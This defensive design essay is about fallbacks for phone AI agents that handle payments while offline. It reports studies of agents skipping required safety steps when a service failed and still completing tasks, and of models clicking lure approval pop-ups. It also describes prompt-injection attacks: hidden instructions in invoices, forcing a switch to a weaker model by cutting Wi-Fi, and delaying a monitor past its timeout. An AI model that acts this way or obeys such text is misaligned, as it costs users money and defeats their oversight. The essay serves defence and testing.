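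A device-bound permission works only with a signature from a key in one phone's hardware, so a thief who copies the permission cannot use it elsewhere. The signature must cover every detail the server relies on. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes another flaw in OpenClaw, in which a paired device could reconnect, give false details about its platform and become eligible for more commands because its signature did not cover those details.

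| Control | Thief with the unlocked phone | Copied permission | Agent misled by hidden text | Honest user offline for hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Stops after expiry | Stops after expiry | Limits the time, not the spending | Stops working |
| Device binding | No protection | Prevents use | No protection | Keeps working |
| Limit on amount and number | Caps the loss | Caps the loss for each copy | Caps the loss | Works until the limit |

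Spending limits work best with device binding. Without it, someone could copy a 50-euro permission to ten offline devices and spend 500 euros before any of them reconnected. The app should also keep its record of the agent's spending in hardware that the phone's holder cannot reset. If the record is in ordinary storage, the holder can restore a backup made before the spending and regain the full allowance, as the shop customer did by putting back an old cookie.

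### The precedent of payment cards

Banks have long accepted this kind of limited risk, using the chip on a payment card as the protected counter. *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes an agreement to keep cards working in shops through disruptions of up to seven days. The scheme has been in force since 1 July 2026 and covers food, medicines and fuel.

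The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains the steps of an offline card payment. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the purchase without contacting the bank. The terminal stores the payment in what is effectively an outbox and sends it when the connection returns. The shop then receives its money, and the bank deducts the amount from the customer's account.

Two limits cap the loss from offline card payments. The card networks agreed to let a shop accept at least 2,000 kronor (about 200 euros) per offline purchase at the issuing bank's risk. The chip also limits total offline spending, and on new cards this limit should cover at least a household's essential purchases for one week. An online authorisation resets the total, and terminals must try to go online before they allow an offline payment.

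Suppose a thief has a card and its PIN, and the card's cumulative offline limit is 3,000 kronor (an invented figure). In shops without a connection, the thief could spend 2,000 kronor and then another 1,000 before the chip declined further purchases. In a connected shop, the bank could block the card at the first attempt. The bank accepts a possible loss of 3,000 kronor so that honest customers can buy food during an outage.

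Some of the conditions do not carry over to an AI agent. A person has to enter the PIN for each card payment, but an agent can pay with nobody present. The Swedish scheme requires the physical card. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* sets a limit of 50,000 krónur per card and excludes cards stored in phones. The two schemes are good precedents for accepting a limited loss, but they are not evidence that a phone is a safe place to hold the permission.

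The maker of an assistant that buys coffee offline might allow 20 euros per purchase and 50 in total, only for food and transport, and require the user's fingerprint each time. The maker should also decide in advance who bears any losses. Total losses could still be large if one flaw affects every phone. With 100,000 users, a 50-euro allowance per phone puts up to 5 million euros at risk, and instructions hidden in a popular menu could reach many agents at once. Requiring a fingerprint reduces this risk if the phone shows the user the amount and the payee.

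The invoice needs none of this. The plumber is not on the train, and can wait until the phone reconnects.

### Switching to a smaller model

An agent that reasons in the cloud needs another model on the device to do anything useful offline. According to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025), Apple's system uses a model with about three billion parameters for basic tasks on the phone and larger models on Apple's servers for more complicated ones. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

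Switching to a smaller on-device model when the connection drops affects security as well as answer quality, because the smaller model may respond differently to prompt injection. Any server-side filters also stop working. If the switch happens during a task, the smaller model reads the conversation so far, including any hidden instructions that the larger model ignored.

In recent tests, small models were not always easier to mislead than large ones. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks and planted hostile instructions in files and program output. These instructions influenced the agent's actions in 29.9 per cent of runs with Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough for a phone, 26.3 per cent with the far larger GPT-5, and 10.4 per cent with Qwen3-4B, another small model. Llama's result is worse than it looks, because the model completed only 17.5 per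 cent of the tasks without an attack.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found a clearer gap between small and commercial models, using hostile instructions collected from real web pages. Models with up to eight billion parameters followed the instructions in 4.2 per cent of runs, compared with 0.6 per cent for two commercial models of undisclosed size. The small models flagged the attack in 4.8 per cent of runs and the commercial ones in 25.1 per cent. The models only had to summarise a page, so the test did not show whether they would have misused tools.

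Size also explains little among the smallest models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) rated the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as vulnerable to 63 per cent of its test prompts and the four-billion-parameter version as vulnerable to none. Those prompts came directly from the user, so the results do not measure resistance to text hidden in an invoice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed more than 271,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models and concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

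Security test scores can be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test in which attacks on Llama 3.1 8B had apparently succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time. The test program had failed to deliver most of the attacks and had counted legitimate use of email and databases as harm. After the correction, none of 43 attacks succeeded, although subtler or cruder ones might have succeeded.

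None of these experiments tested a phone agent that changed models partway through a task, so the maker of such an agent has to test the small model with the same tools and attacks as the large one, and cannot rely on its size or reputation. Other weaknesses may matter as much as injection. In Li's experiments, for instance, the weaker models repeated a write after a lost reply far more often than the strongest ones.

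*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation. On a phone, the small model should therefore not inherit the large model's permissions. It could answer from local data and add entries to the outbox, where the user and the server can both check them later. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of small models in a commercial Android app, supports a similar limit for the sake of reliability. After rewriting the instructions four times in five days, the app's developers found that the features worked best when the model did the least.

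### Whether an attacker can force the switch

If losing the connection is enough to make an agent switch to a smaller model, an attacker can force the switch. For example, the owner of a café hotspot can cut the Wi-Fi. Many phones would then use mobile data, but a basement café may have no mobile signal. If a customer there opens an invoice, the small model would read it. The attacker could have sent that invoice with hidden instructions that the small model would follow but the large one would not.

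*RerouteGuard* (2026) demonstrates a related attack that needs no control of the network. Some services use a program called a router to choose a model for each request, and an attacker can steer it towards a less secure model by adding text to the request.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on deliberate failures. The researchers gave seven models tasks with a required safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and then made the service for that step fail. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent went on without the protection. When random services failed, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of the 50 unsafe runs, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed the missing protection.

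Ma and colleagues then added software that checked the safety requirements again just before each sensitive action. No such loss of protection occurred in 576 runs with this check, compared with 97 in 288 runs without it. They did not test phones or a change of model, but their result supports the rule that losing a connection may reduce what the agent is allowed to do and must never increase it. If the small model can spend 50 euros offline, the café owner may gain up to 50 euros, whereas if it can only prepare payments, the owner gains an outbox entry that the server will check.

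The app should also show which model is running. tianpan.co warns that if the app switches models silently, neither the user nor the developer knows which one produced a bad answer. A label would also let a cautious user postpone an unusual request until the connection returns.

### The case for working locally

Unlike a cloud agent, a model on the phone can read an invoice, a medical letter or a private message without sending it to anyone. *Less Is More* concludes that this privacy gain is real and that small models are already good enough for some commercial apps. Local models also help people whose connection is poor every day, such as technicians in basements or hospital staff on an unreliable guest network.

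Being offline can limit an attack. If an attacker uses hidden text to make the assistant email the user's contacts to a stranger, the message cannot leave the phone without a connection. It waits in the outbox, where the user can see it. The server can also refuse it later, provided the app does not send everything automatically on reconnection. Because the outbox holds private data, the app should encrypt it in case somebody steals the phone.

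If an agent always uses the model on the phone, an attacker cannot make it switch models by cutting the connection. It reads an invoice the same way online and offline, and its maker has only one model to test. The maker can still have the server handle payments, so a user who chooses local reasoning for privacy does not have to accept offline spending.

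## Choosing a safe fallback when the context cannot be verified

Even if the server decides on every payment, the app still has to respond to a user when their request can't be checked. The connection may be down, or a service the server relies on may not respond. The app can refuse, go ahead, or do something smaller, such as saving a draft.

### The facts an action depends on

The context of an action is the set of facts that must be true for the action to be right. For the plumber's invoice, these are:

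- who is asking, and whether that person may still pay invoices
- what they are paying (the payee, the amount and the version of the invoice)
- how fresh these facts are, meaning when the phone last matched the server
- what is already done, for example whether the user's partner or an earlier attempt has paid

AI developers also use "context" to mean the text a model reads. That text can still list an invoice as unpaid an hour after someone has paid it.

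### Fail open, fail closed and the steps between

A system fails open if it proceeds when it cannot complete a safety check, and fails closed if it refuses. An electric door that unlocks in a power cut fails open, which suits a fire exit but not a bank vault. Programmers often make this choice without noticing, through whatever their code does after an error. OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks for web applications includes such faults under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the category as *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*.

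An agent has several options between the two extremes.

| Step | What happens to the invoice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed (fail open) | The agent pays it | The user pays the wrong account, or pays twice |
| Ask the user through another channel | The server asks for confirmation in the user's banking app | The user confirms without reading |
| Queue | The app saves the approved payment for the server to check later | The payment goes out after the user has forgotten it |
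| Save a draft | The app fills in the payment, and the user approves it later | The draft contains old details |
| Read only | The app shows the invoice and the time of its last update | The user relies on an old copy |
| Stop (fail closed) | The app does nothing and explains why | The invoice becomes overdue |

Ordinary software should choose the fallback, because models are poor judges of failures. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sorted tool errors by how the agent should respond. It should repeat the same request after a dropped connection, correct the request after a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if a permission is missing. After a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the request in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one never did. A note naming the problem and the right response helped on one set of tasks but made no measurable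 difference on another. Woo and colleagues recommend repeating a request only if a second copy would do no harm.

Larger models also have trouble identifying faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested models on records of agent runs in which the researchers had planted one of ten kinds of fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right kind in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing. The app's networking code, by contrast, can detect whether it received a reply.

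### Why an attacker can switch off a check that fails open

The case against failing open has three premises:

1. The check needs an answer over the network.
2. Somebody who controls the network can stop that answer at a moment of their choosing.
3. When no answer comes, the app proceeds.

Whoever controls the network can therefore switch off the check. The café owner can do this by discarding the traffic, without breaking the encryption or forging a reply.

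A payment that needs the network has some protection against blocked checks if the gateway that moves the money also makes every check, because an owner who blocks the checks also blocks the payment. If the check and the action take different routes, an attacker can block the check and still let the action through. An agent that taps through a banking app while a separate cloud service monitors it is exposed in this way.

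Some current products fail open. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building company agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside service that looks for threats. According to Microsoft, if no decision arrives within one second, the agent runs the tool by default, though administrators can choose to block the call instead.

Failing open is more defensible for this check than in a payment app, because the check adds to protections that Microsoft builds into the agents and runs between data centres, where someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi has no access. But the agent also sends the outside service the recent conversation and earlier tool outputs. An attacker who could fill these with enough text might delay the answer past the one-second limit.

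In Xu's crash tests of agent software, the version that failed open carried out all 100 actions whose permission was invalid or out of date, while the simplest version that failed closed carried out none. This difference follows from the design. The simplest fail-closed version also processed actions at least as fast as the fail-open one.

Xu's most complete version would not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Developers should therefore decide separately for each dependency what happens when it fails. The case for failing closed is stronger for permission checks than for record-keeping.

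### How browsers handled revoked certificates

Web browsers faced the same choice for more than a decade. A secure website has a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A thief who copies the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the site's owner asks the authority to revoke it. Browsers used to ask the authority whether the certificate was still valid when they connected to a site.

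When browsers could not find out whether a site's security certificate had been revoked, they loaded the page anyway, a policy called soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google software developer, gave two reasons for this in his blog post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012). Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks every site until the guest signs in on a secure page, so a browser that required a successful check could not have opened the sign-in page. Under the same rule, a certificate authority whose server broke down would have taken its customers' sites offline.

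Langley compared soft-fail revocation checks, in which a browser accepts a certificate if it gets no answer from the certificate authority, to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Suppose a café owner has a stolen key for a bank's website. To use it, the owner has to intercept a customer's traffic, and anyone who can do that can usually also block the browser's query to the authority. The browser then accepts the certificate even though it has been revoked.

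Revocation checks that fail open still make attacks harder for anyone who cannot block the checks. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email. An attacker who can send an email usually cannot block the recipient's network requests. Similarly, a cloud service that scans invoices for hidden instructions is worth having even if it sometimes fails to answer, because most people who send a hostile invoice do not also control the recipient's Wi-Fi.

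Chrome replaced most online certificate checks with a list of important revocations that Google sends to every browser in advance. An attacker then has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking a single check during the attack. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the list covered only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 per cent.

Firefox now stores a compressed record of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla enabled this for desktop users starting with Firefox 137, and a later entry in its bug tracker describes the Android release. Online revocation checks had been slow and had revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited. In a security newsletter in spring 2025, Ristić reported that the largest authority, Let's Encrypt,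 planned to stop answering these checks that May.

Short-lived certificates are another remedy, as short-lived permissions are for an agent. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* lists them as exempt from revocation checks.

In *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, GRC, a small American software company, defended failing closed. It had set Firefox to refuse certificates it could not check and reported never having "encountered a single problem". That is evidence about only a few computers, and it does not answer Langley's other concern, that if every browser did the same, attackers could take many websites offline by overloading one authority's server. ImperialViolet (2014) paraphrases a better point from GRC, that a user who downloaded a list of revoked certificates on a safe network would still have it on a hostile one. Chrome and Firefox apply the same principle when they send lists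 in advance.

Certificate revocation lists are only a partial model for agents. Such a list is the same for everyone and can be a few hours old without much harm, but an account balance is private and can change within seconds. A phone could receive a daily list of fraudulent accounts and of tools that the maker has switched off. The list needs an expiry time, after which the app saves drafts instead of acting. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the phone offline so that the app continues to act on an outdated list.

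In May 2026 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, described a similar order of preference after two global outages. Its systems now use the last working configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If none exists, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare's bot filter fails open because its customers would rather have unfiltered visitors than no website. Old data is acceptable for a filter's settings, but not for checking whether somebody has already paid an invoice.

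### Weighing a wrong action against a delay

For actions that do little damage, a simple rule is enough. Let p be the chance that the context is wrong, L the loss if it is, and D the cost of waiting until the app can check. The agent should proceed when

p × L < D.

Suppose p is 1 per cent and the delay would cost the user 0.50 euros in inconvenience. Paying the 120-euro invoice has an expected loss of 0.01 × 120 = 1.20 euros, so the payment should wait. Deleting a wrong draft would take perhaps 0.10 euros' worth of the user's time, so saving a draft has an expected loss of 0.001 euros, and the app should save it at once.

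The rule also accounts for deadlines. If waiting would incur a late fee of 5 euros, D exceeds 1.20 and the calculation favours paying. It also favours paying if p is below 0.50 ÷ 120, or about 0.4 per cent. L should include only what the user cannot recover, so it is lower for a payment that the bank can reverse for up to a day.

All of this depends on p, which a developer would naturally estimate from past records. Suppose the check failed by accident in 100 past payments and the context was wrong in one of them. That gives the 1 per cent used above. If an attacker then causes 20 more failures, each timed to coincide with a forged or already paid invoice, the context is wrong in 21 of 120 cases, or 17.5 per cent, and the expected loss on a 120-euro payment is 21 euros. For a customer sitting in the attacker's café, p is close to 100 per cent.

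An attacker who knows the rule can also exploit its threshold. With p at 1 per cent and D at 0.50 euros, the agent pays anything below 50 euros without a check, so the attacker can send invoices for 49 euros.

The same mistake appears in *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 exchange on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules. Kirk Hall asked browsers to restore soft-fail checks, arguing that an answer in 90 per cent of cases would greatly improve security. The reply quoted Langley's line about the seat belt. Hall's figure may have been a fair estimate for ordinary browsing, but an attacker who blocks the answer puts the victim in the other 10 per cent.

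Risk estimates should therefore decide only whether to run actions that the user can undo. An irreversible action should not run until the server has verified the context, however small the estimated risk. If a maker wants an exception, such as a small offline allowance for food and transport, it should set the exception in advance and cap the total, so that the worst case is known even if every estimate is wrong.

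### Paying the invoice when facts are missing

Suppose a user's phone last synced with the server at 14:00. At 14:03, on a train in a tunnel, the user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice. The phone can show the payee, the amount and the version of the invoice it last received. It cannot verify whether the user is still allowed to pay invoices, whether the plumber has issued a correction, or whether the user's partner has already paid.

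The payment is irreversible, so the app applies the fixed rule instead of calculating p × L. Stopping would be safe, but the user would have to remember to pay the invoice later. Saving a draft would be enough if the user had not yet seen the amount, but they have seen and approved it, so the app queues the payment for the server to check.

The message the app shows next matters as much as what the app does. If the app shows "Payment failed" while the outcome is unknown, the user may pay through the bank instead, and the plumber could be paid twice. The app needs a different message for each state.

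| State of the payment | What the app or server does | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has left the phone | The app queues the payment | "Not paid yet. Waiting for a connection. Invoice last checked at 14:00." |
| The phone sent the request and received no reply | The app locks the payment and repeats the same request | "We don't know yet whether this payment went through. Please don't pay it another way." |
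| The server has never seen this payee | The server asks for confirmation through the bank | "Not paid. Please confirm 120 euros to this new payee in your banking app." |
| A service that checks for fraud does not answer | The server holds the payment | "Not paid. We could not complete a security check. No money has moved." |
| The payment company has confirmed | The app saves the result | "Paid 120 euros at 14:21." |

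The app can offer a working "Cancel" button until it sends the request. After that, it can only offer to ask for a cancellation. As with the gateway's decisions, the app's ordinary code should choose the message, not the model.

### Prompts that the agent can answer itself

Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user answers the prompt. An agent that operates the screen can press "Allow" itself and so approve its own request.

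Agents readily press such buttons. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) added a pop-up to 112 browsing tasks, promising free bitcoin to anyone who clicked "ACCEPT". GPT-4o clicked it in 109 tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. The pop-up was a lure, not a genuine confirmation, and the models are more than a year old, but the trials with file-deletion prompts on Android suggest the same tendency.

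Asking the user to confirm in the conversation is not a safe fallback if the model decides whether they agreed, because an invoice containing "the user has already approved this payment" may lead it to conclude that they did. A code sent by text message is also unsafe if the agent can read the messages, as Doubao could when it forwarded one to another contact.

A useful confirmation has to come through something the agent cannot operate. For a payment, this could be the bank's app on another device or a fingerprint prompt drawn by the phone's operating system. The prompt should show the payee and amount from the request the server is about to carry out, not from the model's description. A fingerprint proves that a person was present, but not that they read the screen.

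### When refusing does harm

Failing closed gives an attacker a new way to deny service only if the check depends on something that the payment does not, such as a separate fraud service that the attacker can overload. The café owner can stop the assistant from paying by cutting the Wi-Fi whether the check fails open or closed, because the payment needs the connection too. Running the check on the same server as the payment removes much of the added risk. The remaining risk is usually less serious than theft, since the user notices the delay and can pay later.

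Protective actions, such as stopping the agent, should go ahead even when the context cannot be verified. If stopping required an answer from a server, someone who wanted the agent to keep spending could block the connection. The stop button therefore has to work immediately on the phone, without any check, and send the instruction to the server when it can.

Users also tire of prompts. The Register (2012) reported that ordinary users typically ignore warnings about invalid certificates, and there is little reason to think they would treat an agent's requests more carefully. Let c be the value of the time and attention a prompt takes. The app should show the prompt only if c is lower than both p × L and D. If c is 0.20 euros, the app should ask about the 120-euro payment, where the alternatives cost 1.20 and 0.50 euros, but not about the draft. The rule for irreversible actions overrides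 this calculation, so the way to reduce prompts is to let the agent do more reversible work without asking.

The most serious objection is that stopping can be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived all at once, and the resulting backlog caused delays that added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

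According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the people who answer a Waymo car's requests for help advise it on the safest action but do not drive it. During the outage, some cars stopped where they were, and Waymo did not explain why they remained stuck for so long. It later paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It also began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they would need less help.

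A car waiting in a junction had failed closed by refusing to proceed, but unlike the parked cars, it was not in a safe place. Waymo's case also shows a weakness in asking people to decide, because one outage can cause thousands of requests when the people answering are busiest. An app maker whose staff approved doubtful payments by hand would have the same problem.

Suppose a phone assistant keeps a record of a patient's medicines, and the patient, who is offline, asks whether they have taken the evening dose. A carer may have recorded it on another phone. If the assistant answers "no", the patient may take a double dose, and if it refuses to answer, the patient may miss one. A read-only fallback is better than either. The assistant can show the last recorded dose and its time, warn that newer entries may be missing, and display the pharmacist's number, which it saved earlier.

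A traveller whose last train home is cancelled also loses a lot by waiting. Here D may be the price of a hotel room, and the maker may decide in advance to let the agent buy a replacement ticket with its capped offline allowance. The attacker can still exploit that exception, but only up to the cap.

### Google Cloud's advice on disconnected agents

Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), security staff at Google Cloud, lean towards keeping the agent running. In *Disconnected but resilient*, they recommend using a large model in the cloud while the connection lasts and a smaller model on the device when it drops, with the conversation carried over. They put fixed safety rules in software between the model and its tools, so that the agent falls back to a safe state if it attempts something outside its limits. If a sensor stops sending data, the agent should recognise that the data is missing and not invent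 instructions. They also want operators to be able to halt a misbehaving agent while it is disconnected.

The advice is mainly about vehicles, drones, industrial equipment and sensors. A drone that loses its signal in flight has to act, but a phone agent handling an invoice can wait until the connection returns. Putting fixed rules between the model and its tools and treating missing information as unknown still suit phones well.

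Carrying over the conversation needs more care because it brings old facts and any hidden instructions with it. The app should mark the facts as unverified and attach the time of the last check. Meyer and Larmanjat also imagine instantly withdrawing an agent's credentials if it misbehaves, which works offline only if the software that does this is on the device. They report no measurements, so their advice is best read as a design proposal.

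### Testing with deliberate faults

A maker can test fallbacks by causing failures on purpose. WAREX, the tool that Kara and colleagues used for the bitcoin pop-up, sits between a browser agent and websites and changes some of the sites' replies. It can delay a page for ten seconds and then return an error, report a server fault, or hold back the code that makes buttons work. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed on three existing test sets.

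| Test set | No fault | Network error | Network error, with an instruction to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

Many agents reported the task as impossible after the first error. Telling them to refresh the page almost eliminated the problem on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, but not on the other two benchmarks. Refreshing is harmless on a news page but may repeat a payment that the page has just submitted. The scores don't reflect this risk because they count only completed tasks, so an agent that sensibly declined to pay would score no better than one that crashed.

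AgentChaos, a separate project, puts faults into the replies that an agent receives from its model. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes 65 settings, which include errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30 per cent of their length. A fault can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls or at random. On a programming test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults cut the success rate of MapCoder, which works in fixed stages, by about 49 percentage points on average. AutoGen, whose agents work by conversation, lost about 19. MapCoder lost the most with each of the four models tested, between 46 and 49 points, so changing the model did little to protect it. The order of the other systems varied by model.

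Shortened replies did the most damage because they looked valid, whereas agents noticed crashes and retried. Attempts to diagnose shortened replies from the results were right only 4.3 per cent of the time. A phone can cause this fault by losing its signal while receiving a reply. The tests covered programming, mathematics and general knowledge, so they did not measure how often a shortened reply would lead to a wrong payment.

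*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar contrast for tools. Its five agent configurations passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned poor data. A test plan that only switches the network off and on would miss the harder cases. For the invoice assistant, a short list might be:

1. Cut the connection before the payment request, between request and reply, and halfway through the model's reply.
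2. Hold the request back until after the app's timeout, then deliver it.
3. Block only the fraud check and leave everything else reachable.
4. Return a hotel's sign-in page in place of the server's answer.
5. Replay yesterday's answer, with the invoice still unpaid.
6. Kill the app while it is sending, then restart it with the phone's clock set back a day.
7. Show the agent a button that approves its own payment.

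After each test, the tester should compare the payment company's records with the app's screen. The invoice should have at most one payment, with a valid approval, and the app should never have shown "Paid" without such a payment. Xu's experiments similarly kept a record at the target system, separate from the agent software's own log. Kara and colleagues installed their own certificate on the test machine so that they could change encrypted replies. An app that accepts only its maker's certificate needs a special test version for this.

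Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends testing how a system performs in a degraded state at least once a month. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises writing down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. A phone app needs the same tests on old versions still in use, because a server update can change how those versions fail.
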